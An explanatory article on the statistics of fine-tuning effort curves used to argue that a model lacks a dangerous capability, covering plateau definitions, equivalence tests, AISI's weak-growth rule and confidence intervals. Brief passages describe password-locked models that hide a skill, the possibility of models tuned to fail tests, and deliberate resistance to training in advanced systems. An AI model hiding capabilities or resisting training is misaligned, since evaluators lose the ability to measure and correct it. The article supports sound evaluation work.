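# Statistical detection of plateaus in noisy dangerous-capability learning curves

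## Fine-tuning effort curves and the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into the control systems of a power grid or producing a pathogen. Developers and outside evaluators run these tests on large language models, usually before release. In a more demanding version, the evaluator trains the model further on hazardous tasks and records its test score at intervals. An effort curve plots this score against the amount of extra training. If the curve rises and then flattens, the evaluator may conclude that more training would not raise the score, and that the model therefore lacks the capability. That conclusion is partly statistical and often rests on a few dozen test tasks.

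### From a test score to a claim of inability

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) points out that cost and ethics prevent evaluators from testing the harm itself. For example, they cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help. They instead use proxy tasks, which they can safely run and score, and on which success should correlate with the dangerous skill. Some are multiple-choice questions, and in others the model acts as an agent, issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. In cybersecurity, the usual proxy is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a secret string inside a deliberately vulnerable system. A fixed set of proxy tasks is called a task suite, and one run at one task is called an attempt.

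A low score on the suite can then support a safety argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through the steps for cyberattacks. The developer starts from a specific route to harm, for example a "technical non-expert" who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and then chooses task suites that stand in for each of those two skills. To determine what score would mean that the model lifts this person to the next tier of attacker, the developer would ideally give the same tasks to real people of both tiers. If the model stays below that score in every test setting, the developer argues that it cannot provide that lift.

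In an inability argument, the evaluator claims that the model cannot cause the harm, even with every safeguard switched off, because it lacks the needed capability. The danger line is the score at which the evaluator would stop making this argument.

Early AI safety cases relied mainly on inability arguments, which claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, as *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes. A *safety case*, a term from nuclear power and aviation, is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic thought inability was probably the cleanest argument available for the models of 2024, but expected to need others as capabilities improved. Britain's AI Security Institute adds that the argument deserves less confidence as scores approach the level considered dangerous.

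### Why developers train their own models on hazardous tasks

A low score may only mean that the evaluator did not try very hard at elicitation. Elicitation is the work done after training to bring out what a model can do, through better prompts, tools such as a command line, more computation per task, or further training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training computation five- to twentyfold would. Shah and colleagues mention a cybersecurity benchmark on which tools and step-by-step reasoning raised performance by up to twenty times.

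Fine-tuning is the form of elicitation that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The evaluator continues training the finished model on a narrower set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, whether the developer published the weights or a thief copied them. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) accordingly treats malicious fine-tuning as something risk testing of an open release should cover, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI ran that test on its own model. Once the weights are out, attackers are in nearly the same position as evaluators, according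 to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). The developer therefore wants to know how far others could raise the score above its current level by fine-tuning.

Another reason to try to raise a model's score applies even if the model never leaves the developer's servers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes in its guidelines on elicitation that outsiders may suspect a developer of having adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test. Active attempts to raise the score make such deception harder.

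In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well fine-tuning recovers a capability that a model is known to have. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden skill by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, while a multiple-choice test took a few hundred. So where the skill exists and the demonstrations are good, the score can rise very early in fine-tuning.

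Teaching a model a new skill takes more data than eliciting one it already has, but scores alone may not show which of the two fine-tuning is doing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden skill and an absent one can start from the same score, and both can improve with more examples. They propose instead to measure how much information training has added to the model. Their measure is the number of bits needed to encode the training answers while the model is still learning from them, minus the number the trained model would need to encode as many new answers.

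Developers fine-tune models on hazardous tasks less than one might expect. The European Union's AI Code of Practice names fine-tuning as an example of an elicitation method, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what eight developers reported for their leading models, lists no fine-tuning on the hazardous tasks. The closest entries are Anthropic's and OpenAI's "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse harmful requests. The table lists no elicitation methods for five of the eight developers.

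Evaluators who fine-tune must decide when to stop. Shah and colleagues concede that there will always be some way to improve the score, and they leave open how much effort is right. Goemans and colleagues advise evaluators to keep revising prompts, tools and fine-tuning until this brings "diminishing returns". A flat effort curve looks like evidence that they have reached that point.

### How evaluators make the curve

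The evaluator first splits the available tasks into three sets that do not overlap. The model trains on one set. The evaluator uses the development set to choose settings and catch faults, and holds back the test set for the final scores. Without this split, a rising curve could mean that the model had memorised solutions, or that the team had tailored its tools to those tasks. METR treats a development score far above the test score as a warning that the team has tailored its tools to the development tasks.

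Training then begins, and the evaluator saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at chosen stages. Every checkpoint attempts every test task under the same conditions (the same prompt, tools and time limit), and the share of tasks it solves gives one point on the curve. The horizontal axis shows fine-tuning effort, which may be measured in examples, training steps or computation.

Some researchers instead start a new run for each point on the curve. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) did this with growing subsets of the data, on school mathematics and general-knowledge questions. With more data, even weaker models began to show the skill. Separate runs take more compute, and their results can differ from those of checkpoints from one long run, because developers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, after the middle checkpoints have been saved.

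Effort curves usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each doubling of effort takes up the same width. On a linear axis from zero to 32,000 examples, the range above 8,000 fills three quarters of the plot, so a curve whose gains come early looks flat nearly everywhere.

Fine-tuning curves also rise and then flatten in harmless settings. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models score low on a task before training, improve with fine-tuning and then stay level as training continues. The difference with hazardous tasks is that evaluators have few of them. Greenblatt and colleagues had between 3,700 and 15,500 problems for each of their main tasks, while a hazardous suite may have fifty.

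One reason these test suites are small is that experts have to write the tasks. For a biology test that Wallace and colleagues used, scientists with doctorates wrote up laboratory procedures from their own work that nobody could find online, and 52 of more than 100 submissions passed the quality check. Another reason is secrecy, since a published suite would spread hazardous material and its solutions could end up in the next model's training data. Some methods of attack are also kept secret for national security, so the people who write the tasks may not know of them. Finally, the more realistic tasks take a long time to build and run. The most demanding cyber test in the same study, in which a model must chain many steps together across an emulated network, has five environments.

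### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a suite of 40 hazardous tasks and sets the danger line at solving 20 of them, or 50%. It fine-tunes its model in a single training run, saves six checkpoints, and has each checkpoint attempt each task once.

| Training examples | Tasks solved (of 40) | Score | Change from previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 10% | |
| 2,000 | 8 | 20% | +4 |
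| 4,000 | 11 | 27.5% | +3 |
| 8,000 | 13 | 32.5% | +2 |
| 16,000 | 14 | 35% | +1 |
| 32,000 | 14 | 35% | 0 |

Each row doubles the effort of the row above. The gain shrinks by one task with each doubling until it reaches zero, and the curve ends six tasks below the danger line. The developer would like to report that more fine-tuning would not raise the score and that the model remains below the line.

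Even this modest design takes a lot of running time. Testing six checkpoints on 40 tasks each requires 240 attempts. If each attempt takes two hours, that is 480 hours, and repeating any attempts or days of training would add more.

### What the flat end could mean

The developer thinks the model has reached its limit under this method. On this view, the model can reach only about 35% with this training data and these tools, and doubling the effort again would make no important difference. The steadily shrinking gains are consistent with this interpretation. If it is correct, it lends some support to the argument that the model lacks the capability when people use a similar method, though the limit depends on the method as much as on the model.

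The same six numbers could also come from a model that is still improving, but too slowly for this suite to show it. One task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the score can't register a one-point improvement from a single doubling. Scores also vary by chance, because an agent that fails a task once may solve it on a second try. A model that gains one task per doubling on average could easily score 14 twice in a row. At one task per doubling, it would need six more doublings, or about two million examples, to reach the danger line. This is a different finding from "more training adds nothing", though whether it should worry the developer depends on what an attacker could afford.

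The steep early part of the curve is not a reliable guide to how quickly the model acquires the capability. Donoway and colleagues show with simplified models that learning the format of an answer produces a quick early effect, distinct from acquiring the capability. The jump from 4 tasks to 11 might come mostly from learning the format, and the model may still be learning the skill itself more slowly.

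The score may also plateau below the model's limit, and poor demonstrations are an obvious possible cause. Greenblatt and colleagues had the password to their locked models, so they knew how well the models could perform. When they trained on demonstrations that were often wrong or that the model could not imitate well, the score stayed below that level however many demonstrations they used. An evaluator without the password would have seen a flat curve and no sign of the missing skill. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists other ways supervised fine-tuning can miss a capability. The data may lack variety, the training procedure may fail, or the model may be able to solve the task by a strategy that none of the demonstrations contains. For much more advanced systems, the list also includes deliberate resistance to training.

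Longer training can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, one model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.73 after two passes through the training data to 0.34 after eight, while scores on the trained tasks generally held. Performance on a hazardous task with a long list of instructions could suffer from that loss, which might cancel out gains in skill and leave the total score flat. Automated scoring can also be unreliable. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers to safety prompts and that automated judges rated such answers unreliably. They studied safety behaviour, but automated judges may well have the same difficulty with incoherent answers to hazardous tasks.

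A low score can also come from faults in the test. METR separates "real" failures, which have no obvious fix, from "spurious" ones that a small correction would remove, such as a refusal on ethical grounds, a bug that cuts off the task instructions, or a scoring script that rejects correct answers. If eight of the 26 tasks that the invented model never solved at the last checkpoint were spurious failures, fixing them could raise its score to 22, above the danger line, without further training.

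A larger suite would help the developer tell a true limit from slow growth, but it would do little to expose a fault of this kind, because a scoring script that rejects correct answers will reject them on 400 tasks just as it does on 40. METR's remedy is to read the record of every failed test run and write down why the model failed. In the example, that means reading 26 records for the final checkpoint and 176 for the whole curve.

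## Defining a plateau and stating the hypothesis to be tested

Suppose the developer in the invented example has read every failure record and repaired the faults, and the model still passes 14 of 40 tasks at both 16,000 and 32,000 examples. Before testing for a plateau, the developer has to decide what would count as one. There are at least four possible definitions, which require different evidence, and two of them have little bearing on whether the model is safe.

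### Four definitions

The most literal definition of a plateau is a slope of zero, meaning that more training adds nothing. No evaluator can confirm this. *Making 'null effects' informative* (2018) notes that no statistical procedure can show that the difference between two groups is exactly zero without measuring the entire population. A curve may also keep flattening toward a limit without its slope ever reaching zero. The developer does not need this definition anyway, since growth of a hundredth of a point per doubling would not make the model dangerous.

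Another definition compares the curve with the value to which it converges. The survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) calls this value the limit performance. It defines the saturation point as the amount of training beyond which every value lies within a small tolerance, ε, of the limit, and the plateau as everything beyond that point. The developer would already have to know the limit to apply this definition. The six scores in the invented curve are compatible with a limit of either 36% or 50%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the curve saturated at 8,000 examples if the limit is 36%, but has not saturated yet if it is 50%.

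Mohr and van Rijn also allow for intermediate plateaus, stretches of nearly constant performance that later give way to growth. An evaluator in the middle of one can't tell it from the final plateau. In The Last Ones, a cyber test from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the model attacks a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). An evaluator who counted only completed attacks and stopped at 20 million tokens would have seen a flat curve at zero.

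The limit also depends on what the effort axis measures. If a developer keeps training on the same 1,000 examples, the curve levels off once the model has learned all it can from them. New examples could still raise the score, so this flat curve is no evidence of how well an attacker with a larger data set could do.

The easiest definition to test uses only growth at the right edge of the curve. The evaluator measures the growth over the last doubling of effort and calls the curve flat if this is below a margin, the largest growth per doubling that the evaluator will treat as negligible. Mohr and van Rijn describe a similar idea, the "pre-exponential point", which is the smallest amount of training at which multiplying the effort by some factor, such as 2 or 10, improves performance by less than a chosen amount. From there on, even a small gain requires a multiple of all the effort so far.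 Taken at face value, the invented scores reach this point at 8,000 examples, for a factor of 2 and a margin of 5 points.

Finally, the evaluator could require the curve's ceiling to be below the danger line. The ceiling is the score that the curve approaches as effort grows without limit. An evaluator can estimate it only by fitting a formula to the scores.

A safety claim depends on the level of the curve as well as its slope. A model that levelled off at 60% would satisfy the first three definitions but still be above the danger line of 50%. The ceiling definition is closest to what the developer wants to claim, but it is stricter than necessary because it covers unlimited effort, which no attacker has. A model at 35% that gained one point per doubling indefinitely would have no ceiling below the line, yet it would need 15 doublings, or about a billion examples, to get there. The developer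 can instead combine growth at the right edge of the curve with the distance to the danger line and an estimate of an attacker's resources.

### Choosing the margin

These quantities together determine the margin. The invented model is 15 points below the danger line. If an attacker could afford three more doublings, to 256,000 examples, growth has to stay below 5 points per doubling for the model to remain under the line. Six doublings would require a margin of 2.5 points, and ten doublings, about a thousand times the effort, a margin of 1.5. (This treats 35% as the model's true score, which is itself uncertain.)

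The arithmetic also assumes that growth per doubling does not pick up again, which can fail even for a curve that never gets steeper per example. Mohr and van Rijn call such curves well behaved and report that most learning curves are, with exceptions mainly in deep learning. But a curve that gains the same amount per example gains twice as much in each doubling as in the one before. If the last 16,000 examples had added 5 points and every further 16,000 added another 5, the curve would be well behaved but would reach the danger line at 80,000 examples instead of 256,000. So a well-behaved curve that gained less than 5 points in the last doubling will gain less than 10 in the next. To conclude more than this, the developer needs to know more about the curve's shape.

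Subject-matter experts have to choose the margin, because statistics cannot determine it. Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, examined how to show that two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream in equivalent amounts in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. He wrote that the margin should be set by experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics, "not by the statistician!" *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that back-pain researchers use a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, because that is the difference at which patients say they feel "slightly better". For a hazardous task suite, the corresponding experts would be people who know what attackers can afford and what they could do if a model solved one more task.

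*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) urges researchers to state the margin prominently and justify it. The developer should also choose the margin before seeing the scores, since anyone who chooses it afterwards can make it wide enough to pass.

### Why a non-significant rise is not evidence of no rise

Many researchers would use no margin and would test the null hypothesis that the model did not improve between two checkpoints. They would keep this assumption unless the data were hard to reconcile with it. If a rise at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance more than 5% of the time, they would call the observed rise non-significant, and some would then report that there was no improvement.

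Tomek and colleagues describe this last step as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that there is one but the data are too few or too variable to show it.

In the invented curve, the largest step between checkpoints is from 4 tasks to 8. If the model had not improved, any task whose result changed would be as likely to be lost as gained. Even in the most favourable case, where the model gained four tasks and lost none, chance alone would produce that result with probability 1/16, or about 6%. So none of the five steps is significant at the 5% level. A developer who read each step as "no rise" would conclude that the curve had been flat since 1,000 examples, although the score more than tripled. Over the whole curve, chance alone would produce ten gains and no losses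 about once in a thousand times.

The usual test also protects against the wrong mistake. Its 5% level limits how often the evaluator reports growth that does not exist, but not how often the evaluator misses real growth, which is normally the more serious error when the capability is dangerous. Real growth is easier to miss with a small task suite, so if a non-significant result were enough, a developer could improve its chances of claiming a plateau by running fewer tasks.

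Drug researchers used to deal with this by also requiring adequate power, which is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. They accepted two drugs as equivalent if the difference was non-significant and the estimated power was at least 80%. Schuirmann showed that this rule penalises precise studies. In his example, differences of up to 20 units count as negligible. An observed difference of 10 units passes if its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is 6, but fails if the standard error is 2, because the difference is then statistically significant. The worst-case chance of wrongly accepting two drugs as equivalent also rises towards 20% as studies get larger.

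### Testing for negligible growth

Schuirmann preferred a test that reverses the hypotheses. The researcher assumes that the difference is large and has to disprove it. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. Write Δ for the true growth between two checkpoints and m for the margin:

- Null hypothesis: Δ ≤ −m or Δ ≥ m
- Alternative: −m < Δ < m

The researcher runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one of the hypothesis that there was a fall of m or more and the other of the hypothesis that there was a rise of m or more. The researcher concludes that the difference is negligible only if the tests reject both hypotheses. This is the same as checking whether the ordinary 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. If it does not, the study has failed to show that the difference is small, but this does not by itself show that the difference is large.

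An evaluator who is worried about dangerous growth needs only the test against a rise. The null hypothesis is then Δ ≥ m, and the evaluator rejects it and reports a plateau if

d + 1.645 × SE < m,

where d is the observed growth, SE is its standard error, and 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% upper bound on growth. If the true growth is at or above the margin, the evaluator will wrongly report a plateau at most about 5% of the time, provided the normal approximation is adequate. With a small suite the standard error is large, so the usual outcome is that the evaluator can't report a plateau.

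To apply this to its last two checkpoints, the developer compares them task by task. Each solved 14 tasks. Both solved 11 of the same tasks, and each solved three that the other did not. The developer counts each task gained at the later checkpoint as +1, each task lost as −1 and the other 34 as 0. The average is 0 and the variance is 6/40, or 0.15. The standard error of the average is the square root of 0.15/40, which is about 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points. The upper bound is therefore 1.645 × 6.1, or about 10 percentage points per doubling.

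The margin was 5 points, so the developer cannot report a plateau, even though the score did not change. If the score grew by 10 points per doubling, the model would reach the danger line after one and a half doublings, at about 90,000 examples.

If observed growth were zero, the standard error would have to fall below 5/1.645, or about 3 points, which is half its present size. Even if only one task had been gained and one lost, the upper bound from the same formula would still be 5.8 points. The developer therefore needs a larger suite, and its size depends on the statistical power the developer wants.

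If the developer leaves out the test against a fall, a final checkpoint that scored much worse than the one before would easily pass, because the remaining test only rules out growth. The developer would benefit from keeping the test against a fall as a check for damage from long training.

Ecologists have applied the same reasoning to slopes. *A statistical test to show negligible trend* (Dixon and Pechmann, 2005) proposed treating a trend in an animal population as negligible if the population would take more than 20 years to double or halve. On a logarithmic scale, that is a slope between −0.0346 and 0.0346 per year. The test found significant evidence of no trend in one of four amphibian populations. A developer could similarly fit a straight line to its last three or four checkpoints and test the slope per doubling. This would use more of the data but would assume that the curve is straight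 across those checkpoints.

Dixon and Pechmann's (2008) reply, also titled *A statistical test to show negligible trend*, discusses a companion test that Camp and colleagues had suggested. Its null hypothesis is that the trend is negligible, so it can show that a trend is large enough to matter. An evaluator who runs both tests can report growth below the margin, growth above it, or an inconclusive result. For the invented curve, the 90% interval runs from −10 to +10 points and includes the margin, so the result is inconclusive. With a very large suite, the developer might instead find growth clearly above zero and clearly below the margin. This would be a plateau as the test defines it, even though the score was still rising slowly.

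Some AI researchers already say when a comparison is inconclusive. *BUDGETBENCH* (Rao and Jaggi, 2026) compared ways of fitting a language model's working material into a limited number of input tokens. In one pilot with 89 items per task, Rao and Jaggi found almost no difference between limited and full input. They did not conclude that the two were equally good, noting that none of their paired intervals established equivalence.

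### The AI Security Institute's rule for weak growth

AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (June 2026) published a numerical rule for the right edge of a curve in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They did no fine-tuning and measured effort as the number of tokens a model uses on a task at test time, but the statistical problem is much the same.

McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment covered six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, often far more than published evaluations use. A model could submit one answer after another. In one condition it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other it received only an acknowledgement. Each model made five attempts at every task in each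 condition. They also reused AISI's results from two cyber tests, in which the models were told whether they had succeeded.

For each attempt they recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. On most of the benchmarks an attempt simply succeeds or fails, so the curve y(t) is the share of attempts that had succeeded by t tokens. Every point comes from the same set of attempts, so the curve can never fall. They measured growth at the largest budget, the cap, as

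g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2).

The numerator is the growth over the last doubling of tokens. Dividing it by log10(2), about 0.301, converts it to growth per tenfold increase in tokens. If g is below 1 percentage point, or about 0.3 points per doubling, they call it "weak remaining growth". This threshold looks far stricter than the one in the invented example, which was 5 points per doubling, or nearly 17 points per tenfold increase.

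| Benchmark | Tasks | Cap (million tokens) | Models still growing at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 10 | all 6 |
| AISI's capture-the-flag suite | 71 | 50 | all 10 |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | 1, with 32 steps | 100 | 3 of 5 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 10 | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 5 | 2 of 6 with feedback, 1 of 6 without |
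| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 30 | mixed, no clear pattern |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 10 | none of 6 |

McFadyen and colleagues point out that the two models that levelled off on The Last Ones probably did so for opposite reasons. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have been too weak to get further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, flattened at a high level, though its average fell short of a complete attack. Only the first of these plateaus could lend some support to a safety argument.

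Feedback also affected whether performance levelled off. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 stopped improving when it was not told whether its answers were right, but was still improving at the cap when it was told. The authors therefore treat weak growth as a property of their procedure, and they don't rule out larger gains with other tools or a different way of allocating tokens.

### How often the rule finds a plateau by chance

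McFadyen and colleagues call their threshold a "descriptive convention". They attach no confidence interval to g and do not offer the rule as a test, so it would be unfair to criticize it for failing as one. An evaluator might still use it as a test, and its error rate is easy to calculate.

FrontierMath had 12 tasks and five attempts at each, so each curve is based on 60 attempts. Each new success raises the curve by 1/60, or 1.7 points, well over the rule's limit of 0.3 points per doubling. The rule therefore indicates a plateau exactly when no attempt first succeeds during the last doubling of tokens.

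Suppose the true growth is 5 points per tenfold increase, five times the threshold. That is 1.5 points per doubling, so each attempt has about a 1.5% chance of first succeeding in the last doubling. If the 60 attempts are independent, the chance that none does is 0.985 to the power of 60, or about 40%. With true growth of 10 points per tenfold increase, the chance is still about 16%. Growth of that size is realistic here, since the models' FrontierMath scores rose by an average of 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, with wide variation.

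Attempts at the same task are unlikely to be fully independent. If they tend to succeed or fail together, and the 12 tasks represent a larger population of similar tasks, the error rate is higher. In the extreme case, where all five attempts at a task have the same result, the 60 attempts provide only as much information as 12 independent ones, and the rule would miss growth of 5 points about 83% of the time.

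A longer flat stretch is better evidence of a plateau. If attempts are independent and true growth is 5 points, the chance of seeing no new success is about 16% over two successive doublings and just under 5% over a tenfold increase. The FrontierMath curves of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened earlier than the others. How much weight those plateaus deserve depends on how early they began. McFadyen and colleagues warn that with 12 tasks the patterns are sensitive to individual items.

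The rule works better on the capture-the-flag suite, whose 71 tasks give 355 attempts. One new success adds 0.28 points, just under the limit, so the rule still allows one new success. If true growth were 5 points per tenfold increase, an evaluator would see at most one new success, and so declare a plateau, only about 3% of the time. If true growth were 2 points, twice the threshold, this would happen about 37% of the time. All ten models' scores were still rising.

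On SWE-Bench Pro, each curve rests on 500 attempts, and the rule again allows one new success. The average gain from 16 million to 30 million tokens, a little less than a doubling, was 0.27 points, or between one and two successes. Whether a model counts as flat or growing therefore depends on a single attempt. Chance alone could explain why the authors found no clear pattern across models and conditions on this benchmark.

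Another source of error in fine-tuning curves is that a later checkpoint can fail tasks that an earlier one solved. In the invented example, the rule gives g = 0 and therefore a plateau at 32,000 examples. But suppose the model gained four tasks and lost two on average with this doubling, which is true growth of 5 points. The losses would equal or outnumber the gains about a quarter of the time, and the developer would then see a flat or falling score.

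AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve has stopped rising with more compute. Evaluators who stop testing on that basis should also report an upper bound on growth. For 60 independent attempts with no new success in the last doubling of tokens, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 16 points per tenfold increase in tokens, sixteen times the threshold for weak growth.

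## Measurement noise and confidence intervals at each point of the curve

If the developer ran the 32,000-example checkpoint on the same 40 tasks again, it would probably not get exactly 14 passes. With 40 other tasks, or a new training run on the same data, the count could change more. Every point on an effort curve has this uncertainty, and the developer needs to know how large it is before drawing conclusions from the curve's shape.

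### Tasks and attempts

There are four main sources of noise. The experts who wrote these 40 tasks could have written others that are easier or harder for this model. The model's answers can vary between attempts because it picks its words partly at random. A random seed sets details of the training run, such as the order of the examples, so another seed would produce a slightly different model. The grader, which may be a script, a person or another model, can make mistakes.

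Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the mathematics for tasks and attempts. Miller treats the tasks as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited supply of similar ones, and assumes that the model has some fixed probability p of solving each task. Let B be the variance of these probabilities between tasks. Let W be the average variance of a single result within a task, which is p(1 − p) for a task that the model either passes or fails. With n tasks and k attempts at each, the variance of the mean score is

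(B + W/k) / n

and the standard error is its square root.

Suppose the invented model's true score is 35%, with B = 0.1225 and W = 0.105, as it would be if the model never solved 44% of the tasks, always solved 14%, and solved the other 42% half the time. With 40 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error is the square root of 0.2275/40, or 7.5 percentage points. Ten attempts per task reduce it only to 5.8 points, and more attempts could never bring it below 5.5, because B/n does not depend on k. If the developer could instead make one attempt at each of 400 different tasks, the standard error would be 2.4 points for the same total number of attempts.

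If the developer only wants to know how well the model does on these exact 40 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no noise, so B drops out and the variance is W/(kn).

| Attempts per task | Standard error for all tasks of this kind | Standard error for these 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 2 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 1.6 |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, calls the score on the fixed suite "benchmark accuracy" and the score on the wider population of similar tasks "generalized accuracy". A plateau in the first does not establish a plateau in the second. If two checkpoints had equal scores after ten attempts per task, the one-sided 95% upper bound on growth in benchmark accuracy would be about 3.8 points, within the 5-point margin.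 The developer could then report a plateau, but only for these 40 tasks.

The narrower target makes sense if the danger line comes from people who attempted the same 40 tasks. A claim about what the model could do for an attacker requires the wider target, since an attacker will face other tasks. Even the standard error for the wider target is probably too small, because it is calculated as if the tasks were drawn at random, whereas experts write the tasks they know how to build and grade.

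The developer can't separate B from W with only one attempt per task, because a task that the model failed once may be impossible for it or merely difficult. With two attempts per task, the developer can roughly estimate W as half the share of tasks on which the attempts disagree. In the example, the developer would expect disagreement on about eight of the 40 tasks.

Miller recommends raising k until W/k is small compared with B. How much this helps depends on the tasks. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second attempt cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited attempts cut it by two thirds. For the invented model, unlimited attempts would cut it by 46%. If the model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, the evaluator can remove the randomness of individual attempts by recording the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.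 This isn't possible when the model works through a long task as an agent.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, because this changes the behaviour under test and can simply move the noise from the attempts to the choice of tasks. In one of Miller's examples, on true/false questions with evenly spread success probabilities, a temperature of zero turns every probability into 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and further attempts can't reduce it.

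### Training runs and graders

Miller's formula describes one finished model, so it has no term for the training run. An evaluator who wants to know what this fine-tuning method achieves in general has to add one. If T is the variance of the true score between runs with different seeds, the variance of a score from one run is

(B + W/k) / n + T.

With r runs, T becomes T/r and W/k becomes W/(rk). (This assumes that a lucky seed helps about equally on every task. It also works poorly if seeds split into good and bad runs.)

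Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error for the fixed suite with ten attempts per task then rises from 1.6 to 3.4 points. Five training runs with two attempts per task would use the same 400 attempts and reduce the standard error to 2.1 points, but the developer would have to pay for training five times. A developer with a single run cannot estimate T, however many attempts it makes per task, because all six checkpoints share one seed.

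Grader errors do not average out in the same way. Let s be the true score, m the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects and f the share of failures that it accepts. The expected score is then

f + s(1 − m − f).

With m at 10% and f at 2%, a true score of 35% appears as 32.8%, and 5 points of true growth appear as 4.4. A grader with constant error rates therefore makes the whole curve flatter than the true one. If the error rates change during training, for example because later checkpoints write in a style that the grader grades less accurately, the measured curve could be either flatter or steeper than the true one.

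Many evaluators now use a language model as the grader. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated such judges and found that statistical tests on their raw scores produce too many false findings. For pass/fail results, closer agreement with human raters reduces the problem but does not remove it. Arawjo recommends having people grade a random subset, using their grades to estimate the judge's bias, and then correcting all the results. Arawjo's package for this, evalstats, requires at least 15 human grades and 50 graded items to compare models. The invented suite has only 40 tasks, which is too few for evalstats but few enough for people to grade them all.

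### Intervals for a single checkpoint

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true score in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual textbook version relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. With p̂ as the observed share of tasks solved, the interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

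For 14 of 40 it runs from 20.2% to 49.8%, and so ends just below the danger line. This formula computes the standard error as if the observed score were the true one. The Wilson interval instead includes every possible true score that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error that each possible score would imply. Solving for the two ends gives

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

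with z = 1.96. The result for 14 of 40 is 22.1% to 50.5%, which includes the danger line.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If a model passes 14 tasks, the interval excludes any high true pass rate that would give 14 or fewer passes with probability below 2.5%, and any low one that would give 14 or more with probability below 2.5%. This guarantees at least 95% coverage when results are independent, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

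A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each score is before the test. If all scores from 0 to 100% are equally plausible, after 14 passes and 26 failures the score follows a Beta(15, 27) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. The Jeffreys interval uses a prior with somewhat more weight near 0 and 100%, so the same results give a Beta(14.5, 26.5) distribution.

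| Method | 95% interval for 14 of 40 | Upper end for 0 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 20.2% to 49.8% | 0% |
| Wilson | 22.1% to 50.5% | 9% |
| Jeffreys | 21.6% to 50.4% | 6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 22.1% to 50.6% | 9% |
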